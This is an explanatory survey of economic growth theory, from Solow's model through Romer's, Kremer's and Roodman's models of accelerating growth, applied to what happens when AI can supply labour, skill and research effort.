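# Economic growth models limited by human labour and skill, and what they predict when AI supplies both

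## Why labour limits growth in standard models

Growth theory studies why output per person rises over decades and what sets the pace. Most of its models since the 1950s assume that an economy can add machines and buildings by investing part of its output, and can keep using an idea forever, but cannot build more people. Labour, skill and research effort therefore set the speed of growth. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt, because an economy can build machines that do cognitive work. Depending on the model, the result is a one-time gain in income, permanently faster growth, or growth that accelerates without limit.

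### Why capital alone runs out

The basic tool is the production function, Y = F(K, L), which gives total output Y for any quantity of capital K (machines, buildings, vehicles) and labour L (hours of work). Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the capital and twice the labour yield twice the output. The reasoning is that a firm can always put up a second factory identical to its first and staff it with identical workers. The most common version is the Cobb–Douglas function:

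Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

Here A stands for whatever makes the same inputs yield more. The exponents come from income data. In competitive markets, firms pay each input its marginal product, the output that one more unit adds, so with this function the exponents equal capital's and labour's shares of income. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) puts capital's share of US private business income at an average of 34.2% between 1948 and 2000, which is where the customary one third comes from.

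If capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. Doubling output takes eight times the capital, because each new machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less than the one before.

Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, produces 100 units a year, invests 20% of that, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. In the first year it adds 20 units of capital and loses 5, so capital grows by 15%. But as capital approaches 800, output approaches only 200. At that level, the economy invests 40 units a year and loses 40 to wear, so growth stops. Raising the investment rate to 40% restarts growth, but only until output levels off at about 283, which is 41% higher than before.

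Economists call a one-time gain like this a level effect, and a permanent change in the growth rate a growth effect. An economy growing at 2% a year gains 41% in about seventeen and a half years anyway. If its growth rate rises from 2% to 3%, it takes about 35 years to get 41% ahead of where it would have been, but the gap keeps widening after that.

Robert Solow published this model in 1956. In the earlier theory of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, technology fixed the ratio of capital to output, so a country with idle labour could double its growth by doubling its saving. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that this recipe had sounded implausible to him, though he could no longer remember exactly why. He replaced the fixed ratio with diminishing returns to capital.

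Without diminishing returns to capital, investment alone could sustain growth. If output in the example had stayed at one unit for every unit of capital, investing 20% of output would have kept the economy growing at 15% a year for ever. Economists call this the AK model, after its equation Y = AK. Its growth rate is sA − δ, where s is the investment rate and δ the rate of wear, so a higher investment rate permanently raises growth. In a 2001 addendum to his lecture, Solow objected that this requires returns to capital to be exactly constant, not just nearly so. He saw no convincing reason in evidence or theory to expect that.

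The AK equation has no labour in it. Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can build more of it by investing output. Labour in modern economies is not accumulable, since people do not have more children as their countries get richer. In Solow's model, population growth raises total output but does not by itself raise income per person, because the extra output is shared among more people.

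### Skill and ideas

The same number of people can produce more if they gain human capital, the skill and knowledge that make an hour of their work more productive. Schooling is the part of human capital that economists measure best. The average American worker had 9 years of education in 1940 and 12 in 1980. Jones calculated that if each year of schooling raises earnings by about 7%, this increase added roughly half a percentage point a year to growth in output per worker. Schooling rose more slowly among Americans born after 1950, and it had almost stopped rising for the youngest groups in his data.

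Human capital, like a machine, can be used in only one place at a time. A surgeon's skill, for example, can serve only one operating theatre at once. The economist Paul Romer built his theory of growth on the contrast between such things and ideas, which any number of people can use at once without using them up. He called this property of ideas non-rivalry. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of that work, gives one of Romer's favourite examples, the recipe for oral rehydration therapy. A little sugar and some cheap salts, dissolved in water in the right proportions, make a drink that saves a child with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each batch uses up some sugar and salts but leaves the recipe available to everyone else.

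A firm that builds a second factory has to duplicate the building, the machines and the workers, but not the design of the product, because both plants can use the same one. Doubling the physical and human inputs is therefore enough to double output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. Similarly, one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the first spreadsheet program could do so for every office worker in the world. Output per person thus depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. New ideas allow growth to continue despite diminishing returns to capital, but growth still depends on people because, in these models, they do the research.

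Nobody can count ideas directly, so it is hard to say how much of past growth came from them. Economists instead measure total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. TFP, the A in the Cobb–Douglas equation, includes ideas but also anything else that changes how much given inputs produce, such as whether talented people get into jobs that suit them.

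Solow found in 1957 that US output per hour had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that only about an eighth of the increase came from more capital per hour of work. He attributed the rest, his residual, to technical change "in the broadest sense". For 1948 to 2013, Jones attributed 2.0 points of the 2.5% annual growth in output per hour to TFP, 0.3 to better education and other changes in the workforce, and 0.1 to a rise in capital relative to output. His method credits TFP with the extra capital that better technology leads to. With a capital share of one third, a 1% rise in A raises output by 1% at once and by 1.5% after the extra investment has accumulated. Estimates of schooling's contribution vary more. Edward Denison, whose figures Solow quoted, put it at 30% of the growth in output per worker between 1929 and 1982. In all three accounts, capital contributes much less than technology.

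### How easily capital replaces labour

The 26% figure depends on the Cobb–Douglas form, and in particular on how readily that form lets machines stand in for workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker by σ per cent. At σ = 0 the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one without the other is useless. Cobb–Douglas is the case σ = 1. For other values, a standard form with the same starting shares is

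Y = [⅓ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ⅔ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to Y = 1 / (⅓/K + ⅔/L). The table holds labour at 1 and adds capital.

| Capital | Output, σ = 1 | Labour share, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Labour share, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 1.00 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 67% | 1.20 | 80% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 67% | 1.41 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 67% | 1.50 | over 99.9% |

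With σ = 1, output can grow without limit, but it rises slowly and raising it takes many machines. With σ = 0.5, output never exceeds 1.5, however many machines the economy builds, and nearly all income goes to the scarce input. When food was scarce, people likewise spent a much larger share of their incomes on it.

When σ is above 1, production no longer requires labour, and accumulating capital can sustain growth without new technology. But labour's share of income then falls towards zero. In their review of the models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that this conflicts with the history of the labour share, and that estimates from various times and settings put σ well below 1.

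If they are right about σ, better machines run into the same ceiling as more machines. Technology that multiplies labour, so that an hour of work counts for two, raises that ceiling. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that, in this framework, steady growth in output per person and in wages requires labour-multiplying technology. (At σ = 1 the distinction disappears, because an improvement to capital has the same effect as a suitably sized improvement to labour.) When technology makes each hour of labour count for 2% more every year and investment keeps up, output per person and capital per person both grow at 2% and the income shares stay constant. Economists call this a balanced growth path.

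### The two regularities

Growth theorists wanted models with a balanced path because rich countries seemed to be on one. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that, in British and American data, output per person had grown at a roughly constant rate over long periods and labour had received a roughly constant share of income.

US income per person has grown steadily over the long run. It rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, or 2.0% a year. Jones found growth of 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007, a small difference given that the later period included the Great Depression and a world war. More recent figures are for output per hour rather than income per person. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US nonfarm business grew by 2.2% a year between late 2019 and the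 third quarter of 2026, the same as the average since 1947.

The evidence for a constant labour share is weaker. The same release puts the share at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Yet the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR, 2024), a Washington think tank, found no downward trend, with a share of 67.7% in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023. It counted only corporations and subtracted the cost of replacing worn-out capital before calculating the share. That subtraction matters because firms now own more software and computers, which lose their value quickly.

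Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, argued that for questions about production, total income should include the cost of replacing worn-out capital, because replacing it uses up real resources. Using this measure, he found that labour's share of income in the United States had fallen by around 7 percentage points since the Second World War. His measure seems better for growth models, and it shows a gradual, limited decline. Economists had long cited the share's constancy as a reason to set σ at 1 or to assume that technology improves only labour. Because the share has declined, both assumptions are only approximations. Karabarbounis thinks automation and information technology are the most plausible causes of the decline, but notes that other economists disagree.

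*The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2009) revised Kaldor's list half a century later, shifting the emphasis from physical capital to ideas, institutions, population and human capital.

### Exponential and explosive growth

Growth at a constant rate is exponential. At 2% a year income doubles every 35 years, however rich the country already is. Over a much longer period the rate has not been constant. In Western Europe and the United States, by Jones's figures, income per person grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820 and by 1.94% a year in the twentieth century. One equation covers both kinds of behaviour:

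dy/dt = a · y^(1+ε)

Here y is income, and dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = a · y^ε. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is negative, growth slows as income rises, but it never stops. If ε is positive, growth speeds up as income rises, so it is explosive, or hyperbolic.

The explosive case reaches infinity at a date that a little calculus supplies. Instead of y, follow y^(−ε), which shrinks as income grows. Its rate of change is −ε · y^(−ε−1) · dy/dt, and putting in the equation for dy/dt leaves −εa, a constant. So y^(−ε) falls in a straight line from its starting value y₀^(−ε) and hits zero after y₀^(−ε)/(εa) years. Today's growth rate is g₀ = a · y₀^ε, so the waiting time is

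T = 1 / (ε · g₀)

With growth of 2% today, T is 50 years if ε = 1 and 500 years if ε = 0.1. When ε = 1, income doubles in the first 25 years, by which time growth has reached 4%. The next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that just over six. This path looks ordinary at first. After ten years income is up by 25%, compared with 22% on the exponential path, and a single recession could hide that difference.

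Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the economy by that date at the latest. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recounts the best-known cautionary example. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and jokingly announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth has fallen by half since peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found that the model no longer produces infinities once it includes natural resources that growth can deplete, and that an explosion can then turn into a collapse.

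### When an economy can build its labour

Trammell and Korinek describe AI as a technology that could let capital "self-replicate". If machines could do everything that L does in the production function, a second factory would need only more capital, so the argument for constant returns to capital and labour together would apply to capital alone. This would give the AK model the foundation that Solow said it lacked when he rejected it as a special case (setting aside land and raw materials, which the basic production function leaves out). If machines also did the research, more output could be used to build more machines, which would find more ideas and raise output again, and ε could turn positive. But if machines did only part of the work, and σ between their part and the human part were below 1, the economy might be in the situation shown in the last row of the table, where a thousand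 times the capital raises output by only half. The question for growth theory is therefore what happens when an economy can build a substitute for labour, and how complete that substitute must be before labour stops limiting growth.

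## Skills and researchers as the source of growth, 1965 to 1990

In Solow's model, technology improves at a steady rate that the model doesn't explain. Between 1965 and 1990, economists built models in which growth comes from people choosing to learn or do research. These models' predictions are quite different if machines can do the learning or the research.

### Growth from learning

Hirofumi Uzawa published an early model of this kind in 1965. As he told Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell, in *An Interview with Hirofumi Uzawa*, he regarded it as a "mere extension" of Solow's. The economist Robert Lucas adapted it two decades later. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, defined human capital, h, so that a worker with skill h produces as much as two workers with half that skill. Each worker spends a share u of the available time producing and the rest learning, and skill grows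 according to

dh/dt = δ(1 − u)h

Here δ is the speed of learning (in the AK model, δ stood for wear). Dividing the equation by h gives the growth rate of skill, δ(1 − u). For the United States between 1909 and 1957, Lucas estimated that δ was 5% and u was 0.82, so people spent 18% of their time learning and skill grew by 0.9% a year.

With N workers and unchanging technology, output is

Y = K^(1/3) · (u·h·N)^(2/3)

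Skill multiplies labour here, as technology does in Solow's model. Output and capital per person therefore grow at the same rate as skill on the balanced growth path, g = δ(1 − u).

The share of time people spend learning depends on what learning pays. Suppose δ is 5% and someone gives up $100 of pay to study now. A year later they can study less and earn about $105 more, ending up with the skill they would have had anyway. Learning thus pays a return of δ. People also need a reason to postpone consumption. They accept consumption growing at rate g if the interest rate is ρ + θg, where ρ measures their impatience and θ how strongly they prefer smooth consumption. With a constant population, setting the two returns equal gives

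g = (δ − ρ)/θ

If δ is 5%, ρ is 2% and θ is 2, the economy grows by 1.5% a year and people spend 30% of their time learning. Faster learning or greater patience raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in Solow's model greater patience raises only the level of income. Economists call this endogenous growth, meaning growth that constant effort in education or research can sustain for ever.

Lucas also assumed that people produce more when those around them are skilled. He needed this to explain why output per person grew by 1.4% when skill grew by only 0.9%. He estimated that a 1% rise in average skill adds about 0.4% to output, on top of what workers gain from their own skill. He did not know whether other evidence supported that number, though he suspected that high city rents reflected the same effect. The effect makes growth in his model faster but isn't needed to sustain it.

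### Why the equation has to be linear

Growth depends on the h on the right-hand side of the learning equation, because with it a given amount of study raises skill by the same percentage however skilled people already are. If the equation contained h^ζ instead, skill would grow at the rate δ(1 − u)h^(ζ−1). With ζ at 0.5, growth would halve every time skill quadrupled, and would fall towards zero even if people studied full-time. With ζ above 1, growth would be explosive. Only ζ = 1 gives steady growth, so Solow's complaint that the AK model needs exactly constant returns applies here too.

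Individual careers seem to be evidence against linearity, since people learn quickly when young, then slowly, then hardly at all. Lucas replied that this could happen because older people have fewer years left to use what they learn. He cited work by Sherwin Rosen showing that a linear equation is consistent with data on earnings. Because people's skills are lost when they die, the equation can describe a family or a country over centuries only if each generation starts from a level proportional to what the previous one reached. Lucas assumed this and did not explain how it happens.

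This assumption is strong, because if skill grows by 1.4% a year, people have four times as much of it after a century, even if they spend the same share of their lives studying. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) argued that theories like this treat two different things as one. By his definition, a college-educated engineer has the same human capital as one a hundred years earlier, because both gave up the same number of years of work to study. The modern engineer gets more done because there is more knowledge to use. This seems right, and it means that much of the growth in Lucas's h is really growth in ideas.

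### Two models in which skill raises only the level of income

Human capital need not drive growth at all. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, added it to Solow's model as one more input that an economy accumulates by investing (this Romer is David, not Paul). With the rounded exponents that fit their data,

Y = K^(1/3) · H^(1/3) · (A·L)^(1/3)

The exponents on the two kinds of capital add up to two thirds, so investing in both still has diminishing returns. Doubling the share of income that goes into education eventually doubles income per person. The economy covers half the distance to the new income level in about 35 years, and growth then returns to the rate of technical progress, which the model does not explain.

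They tested this on differences in income between countries in 1985. In a sample of 75 countries, investment and population growth alone accounted for 59% of the variation, but only if capital's exponent was 0.59, far above its share of income. Holding the exponent at one third cut the figure to 28%. When they added secondary-school enrolment, the model accounted for 77%, with the exponents on capital and skill both close to 0.3. That is a good fit for such a simple model, although it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among 22 rich countries. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a note from a Washington research organisation, objected that the model implies teachers in rich countries are 50 times as good at teaching skills as those in poor ones, and that it treats the benefits of skill as going only to the learner.

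A much older model gives education a different job. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, assumed that educated people are quicker to understand and adopt new methods. As evidence they pointed to American farmers, among whom the better educated had taken up profitable innovations earlier, though they conceded that family wealth might explain part of the pattern. In their model T is the best technology known and A the technology in use:

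dA/dt = Φ(h) · (T − A)

The adoption speed Φ rises with education. The best available technology, T, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If the technology in use, A, grows more slowly than T, the gap between them widens, which speeds up adoption until both grow at the same rate. In the long run the gap, as a fraction of A, equals the growth rate of T divided by Φ. If T grows by 2% a year and Φ is 4%, the gap is 50% of A, so the technology in use is two thirds as good as the best available. More education narrows the gap but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

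Nelson and Phelps warned that simply adding education to the production function could badly misdescribe its role. In their model, education would eventually become worthless if technology stood still, because there would be nothing new to adopt. In the model of Mankiw and colleagues, education would keep raising output indefinitely even without new technology.

### Research for profit

Neither of those models explains where new technology comes from. Romer asked why a private firm would pay for research when others can use the result. He imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make it. Making more drives takes no more engineering. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more drive, sales cover only the factory and the workers, not the engineers. A firm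 therefore needs some monopoly power to profit from research.

In Romer's model a patent supplies it. The inventor of a new machine alone may produce it, and charges more than it costs. (With an exponent of one third on capital, the rental price is three times the cost.) Competition to own patents pushes the price of a design up to the value of all its future profits, and that is what researchers earn. The patent does not stop other inventors from reading the design and learning from it, so every design makes all later research more productive. This gives

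dA/dt = δ · H_A · A

where A is now the number of designs, H_A the human capital in research, and δ its productivity. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ·H_A. Later economists use the more general idea production function dA/dt = νR^λ A^(1−β), in which R is research effort. Romer's equation is the case λ = 1 and β = 0.

Skilled people can work in research or in manufacturing, and they move between the two until both pay the same. A higher interest rate makes future profits worth less today, so it pushes people out of research. Romer found that manufacturing employs an amount Λ/δ times the interest rate, where Λ depends on the exponents in the production function. The rest of the total H does research, and so

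g = δH − Λ × (interest rate)

Putting in ρ + θg for the interest rate, as in Lucas's model, gives

g = (δH − Λρ) / (1 + θΛ)

If skilled labour, unskilled labour and capital each have an exponent of one third, Λ equals 1.5. With ρ at 2%, θ at 1 and δH at 8%, the economy grows by 2% a year and a quarter of its human capital is in research. Doubling H more than doubles growth, to 5.2%, because the share in research also rises. If H falls to 37.5% of its original level or below, growth stops, because the returns to research are too small and come too late to draw any skilled workers away from manufacturing. Romer suggested that this might help explain why some poor countries had hardly grown, but he added that a full explanation would have to include why they had so little human capital.

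Economists call the link between the size of H and the growth rate a scale effect. It also implies that two identical countries would both grow faster if they merged their economies. In support, Romer cited Kenneth Sokoloff's finding that patenting in American counties in the early nineteenth century rose sharply after a canal or a dredged river connected them to wider markets. This is evidence that larger markets encourage invention, but it does not show that they raise growth permanently. Research effort has since multiplied in rich countries without growth speeding up.

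Neither the number of unskilled workers nor the cost of making machines affects growth in the model. Cheaper machines make patents more valuable, but they raise skilled pay in manufacturing by just as much, so nobody changes jobs. Romer warned that these effects cancel exactly because of the functions he chose. He also acknowledged that, because the research equation makes research productivity proportional to A, "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If research productivity rose less than in proportion to A, pay in manufacturing would rise faster than pay in research, people would leave research, and growth would slow. He kept the proportional form partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

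### Putting AI into the equations

The middle column of the table gives the authors' own conclusions. The right-hand column shows what their equations predict if AI multiplies the relevant human input by ten, although none of the authors applied them to AI. These predictions use the exponents and example values above and leave out Lucas's spillovers between workers.

| Model | The authors' conclusion | Effect of a tenfold input from AI |
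|---|---|---|
| Lucas | More time spent learning raises growth permanently | Skill × 10: income rises 4.6-fold at once and tenfold in the end, with growth unchanged |
| Mankiw and colleagues | More investment in education raises the level of income | Human capital × 10: income rises 2.2-fold at once and tenfold in the end, with growth unchanged |
| Nelson and Phelps | More education brings technology in use closer to the best available | Adoption speed × 10: income ends up 43% higher, with growth unchanged |
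| Romer | More human capital raises growth permanently | Human capital in research × 10: growth rises from 2% to 20% a year |

The first three rows show level effects, but two of these results change if AI does more than multiply the input once. In the model of Mankiw and colleagues, unskilled labour is the only input that investment cannot supply. They noted that the model would generate endogenous growth if the exponents on the two kinds of capital added up to one. Machines that replaced unskilled workers as well as skilled ones would have the same effect.

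For Lucas's model, the important difference between AI systems and human workers is that a trained AI system can be copied. Every human worker has to give up time to learn, and every new generation has to learn again. One AI system could learn full-time while thousands of others worked full-time, and the others could then receive a copy of what it had learned. Skill would grow at δ, the fastest rate the equation allows, with almost no loss of output. Lucas estimated δ at 5% a year from data on American workers, but there is no reason why machines should learn at the same speed. An economy could also invest in more computers to run more copies. Effective labour could then be accumulated like capital, as in the AK model, and growth could continue even if skill stopped improving.

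Romer came close to this point when he contrasted skills with designs. He wrote that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and that each person's skill is lost when they die. He listed software among the things that outlive their makers. A trained AI system is software with a skill. What it has learned is non-rival, like a design, and only the computers that run it are rival.

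Romer's own equation gives the most dramatic results, because ten times the human capital in research permanently raises the growth rate tenfold. Growth of 2% a year would become 20%, and income would double every three and a half years. If all human capital increased tenfold and people could choose where to work, growth would reach about 31%, because a larger share of human capital would move into research. Romer held total human capital, H, fixed, and thought that in reality it must approach an upper limit because people have only so many years to study. That limit does not apply to machines. If the number of machine researchers doubled every two years, growth would go from 2% to 4% after two years and to 64% after ten, and would keep rising.

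Even then, income would be finite at every date. That changes if the economy spends a fixed share of its output on machine researchers. If the cost of building each one stays constant and output is proportional to A, then H_A is also proportional to A, and dA/dt is proportional to A². This is the explosive equation with ε = 1, in which A reaches infinity 50 years after its growth rate is 2% a year, or five years after it is 20%.

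These results also assume that a machine can replace a researcher completely. H_A is a single total in which every unit of human capital counts equally, so the equation cannot describe a machine that does nine tenths of a researcher's work and leaves the rest to a person.

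## Population and the long acceleration of growth, models since 1993

The last section ended with an economy that uses its output to add researchers, which makes its growth explode. For most of history, economies may have done something similar without machines, because more food meant more people.

### More people, more ideas, more food

The best-known model of this loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made output depend on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land, which drops out of the equation if we set it to 1:

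Y = A · P^α

Since nobody can add land, twice the people produce less than twice the output, and income per person, A · P^(α−1), falls as population grows. From Thomas Malthus, Kremer took the assumption that population rises when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts quickly, income always returns to ȳ, and

P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Here 1 − α is land's share of income. Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of that share. At one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people at the same income per person.

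The rest of the loop is Romer's non-rivalry. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and everyone can use the invention, so technology grows at the rate gP, where g is inventiveness per person. (This is the idea production function with λ = 1, β = 0 and the whole population doing research.) Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, which gives

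population growth rate = [g/(1 − α)] · P

Twice as many people therefore grow in number twice as fast. This is the explosive equation with ε = 1.

The result doesn't depend on Romer's proportional research equation. With other values of λ and β, the population growth rate is proportional to P raised to the power λ − β(1 − α), and growth is explosive whenever that power is positive. For example, if λ is 1 and each invention adds a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage, β is 1 and the power is two thirds. Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because better technology supports a larger population with more inventors.

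### Kremer's two tests

For his first test, Kremer collected estimates of world population at 38 dates, from 125,000 people in one million BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. By these estimates, population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. He found that each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth (standard error 0.03), and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Starting the data in 200 BC instead gave 0.54 percentage points. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death are exceptions, as are the most recent decades. The line implies growth of 2.3% a year in the 1980s, but the actual figure was 1.8%.

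Any two accelerating series will correlate, whatever the cause, so Kremer considered a rival explanation in which technology speeds up its own growth and population follows. With land's share at one third, this explanation fits the population record only if each doubling of technology multiplies technology's growth rate by eight. But technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without any increase in its growth rate.

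Kremer's second test compared regions that had no contact with each other. Modern countries would not test the model, because they use each other's inventions. Belgium, he pointed out, is rich without having invented much of what it uses. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. In the table, Kremer chose the value of g that makes the model match the Old World.

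| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that remained inhabited, and 1 in 120 for all five.

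The ranking is striking, but it is only one ranking, of five places that also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model predicts magnitudes less well. It underpredicts the Americas by a factor of six, and the value of g that fits the Old World is about six times the value from the first test.

### Fewer and better-educated children

Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth had to stop accelerating. Population can grow only so fast, and once technology outpaces it, income per person rises. Based on evidence about fertility, he assumed that people above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer.

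Oded Galor and David Weil supplied a reason in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), the founding paper of what economists call unified growth theory, which tries to cover stagnation, take-off and modern growth with one set of equations. Parents in their model care about their own consumption and about how many children they have and how skilled those children are. Raising a child takes a fraction τ of a parent's time, and educating the child takes a further fraction e. Parents who are comfortably above subsistence give a fixed share γ of their time to children, so the number of children per parent is

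n = γ/(τ + e)

Wages don't appear in this equation because higher pay makes children more affordable but also raises the income parents give up to care for them, and the two effects cancel. But near subsistence, parents must work most of the time just to eat, so higher pay frees time for more children, as in Malthus.

Parents choose more education for their children when technology is changing faster. As in Nelson and Phelps's model, education helps people cope with new methods, so when methods hardly change it isn't worth the time and e is zero. Suppose γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.15. Without education, each parent has two children and the population doubles every generation. If parents respond to faster technical change by putting another 0.15 of their time into each child's education, they have one child each and the population stops growing. The loop therefore ends once a large population has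 sped up technology enough to make education worthwhile, because parents then use the gains for schooling instead of more children. Technology keeps improving because educated people also invent more.

World fertility fell by half, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures quoted by Roodman. Galor has argued that demand for education was the main cause. Kremer listed other possible causes, including the rise in women's wages relative to men's and changes in how much parents and children support each other. In growth models, any of these causes means that more output no longer leads to more people, so labour is no longer an accumulable input.

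### A fitted curve that ends in 2047

Roodman's statistical model, which the first section mentioned for its treatment of natural resources, leaves these mechanisms out. It follows one quantity, gross world product (GWP), the output of all countries together:

growth rate of Y = s · Y^ε + δ + random shock

The constant δ represents steady wear or improvement. The effects of shocks carry forward, so a plague in one century delays growth in later ones. The output data, in 1990 dollars, run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Roodman estimated ε at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Projecting from 2019, he found a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

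To test how well the model handles turning points, Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and checked where the next output figure fell in the predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, while all four figures since 1990 were low in the range. When the model is fitted to the whole series, the percentiles drift steadily downwards from 1960. The model treats shocks as independent, so these runs of high and low results mean that it lacks something. Galor and Weil's theory suggests that the missing factor is fertility, which fell during the slow period. Roodman's equation does not include fertility, so it can account for the slowdown only as a run of negative shocks.

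On the fitted curve, output should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, 28 years before the curve's end date of 2047. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. With the same ε and that growth rate, the formula T = 1/(ε · g₀) gives 50 years instead of 28. The 2047 date therefore assumes that growth immediately returns to the curve. Fitting the model to population alone, where the slowdown is clearer, moves the median date to 2175.

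Roodman took the fit as a sign that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable and may one day boom or collapse. He did not offer 2047 as a forecast.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

All this assumes that the ancient figures are reliable. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the data and found very little support for a smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that a one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

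The data sets are also not independent of one another. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from an atlas of population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Angus Maddison, whose estimates of past output Roodman used, also drew heavily on that atlas for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

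An error in the population estimate for AD 1 could turn the apparent acceleration into a slowdown. Kremer's series has 170 million people in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, growth was 0.042% before and 0.034% after. Roodman cites one set of error margins that puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at plus or minus 75%.

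Roodman tested for bad data by multiplying the oldest figures by 2.7 in one run and dividing them by 2.7 in another, with smaller corrections for later dates. The median date moved only to 2043 and 2050, which shows that it depends mainly on recent centuries. This doesn't answer Garfinkel's objection, because moving all the old figures in the same direction leaves the shape of the curve largely unchanged. Kremer had a better defence, that random errors should hide his pattern. An estimate too low for one date makes growth after that date look too fast, so low populations would seem to grow quickly.

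Archaeologists have tried to measure early population growth independently, by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming populations in Europe grew no faster than foraging populations in North America at the same time. This counts against any account in which farming itself sped up growth, whether gradually or suddenly.

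The main alternative to a smooth curve comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which describes two million years of output as a series of periods of steady growth, or modes, each much faster than the one before. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and goes unnoticed until it outgrows the old one. Extrapolating from the earlier jumps, Hanson suggested that another could come within a century, with output doubling in days.

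Commenting on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without adding any for jumps. He argued that growth clearly sped up after 1500, where the data are better, and that a model with three steady rates fits that period badly despite having more parameters. He conceded that the slow growth of recent decades fits the jumps model better. Roodman, also commenting, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is proportional to output (ε = 1), although any ε above zero produces explosive growth. But he agreed that growth may accelerate in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

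Garfinkel seems right about the period before 1500. We cannot tell from the records whether growth accelerated smoothly or in one or two jumps, and fitting the curve more carefully will not change that. The acceleration from 1500 to the 1960s is well established, but it is a single episode that fits either account.

### Machines in place of people

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, based an argument about AI on this history. He wrote that over the past 10,000 years labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, and growth accelerated. Then fertility fell, labour stopped responding to output, and growth in the leading economies steadied. Machines that can do people's work and can be bought with output would make labour accumulable again.

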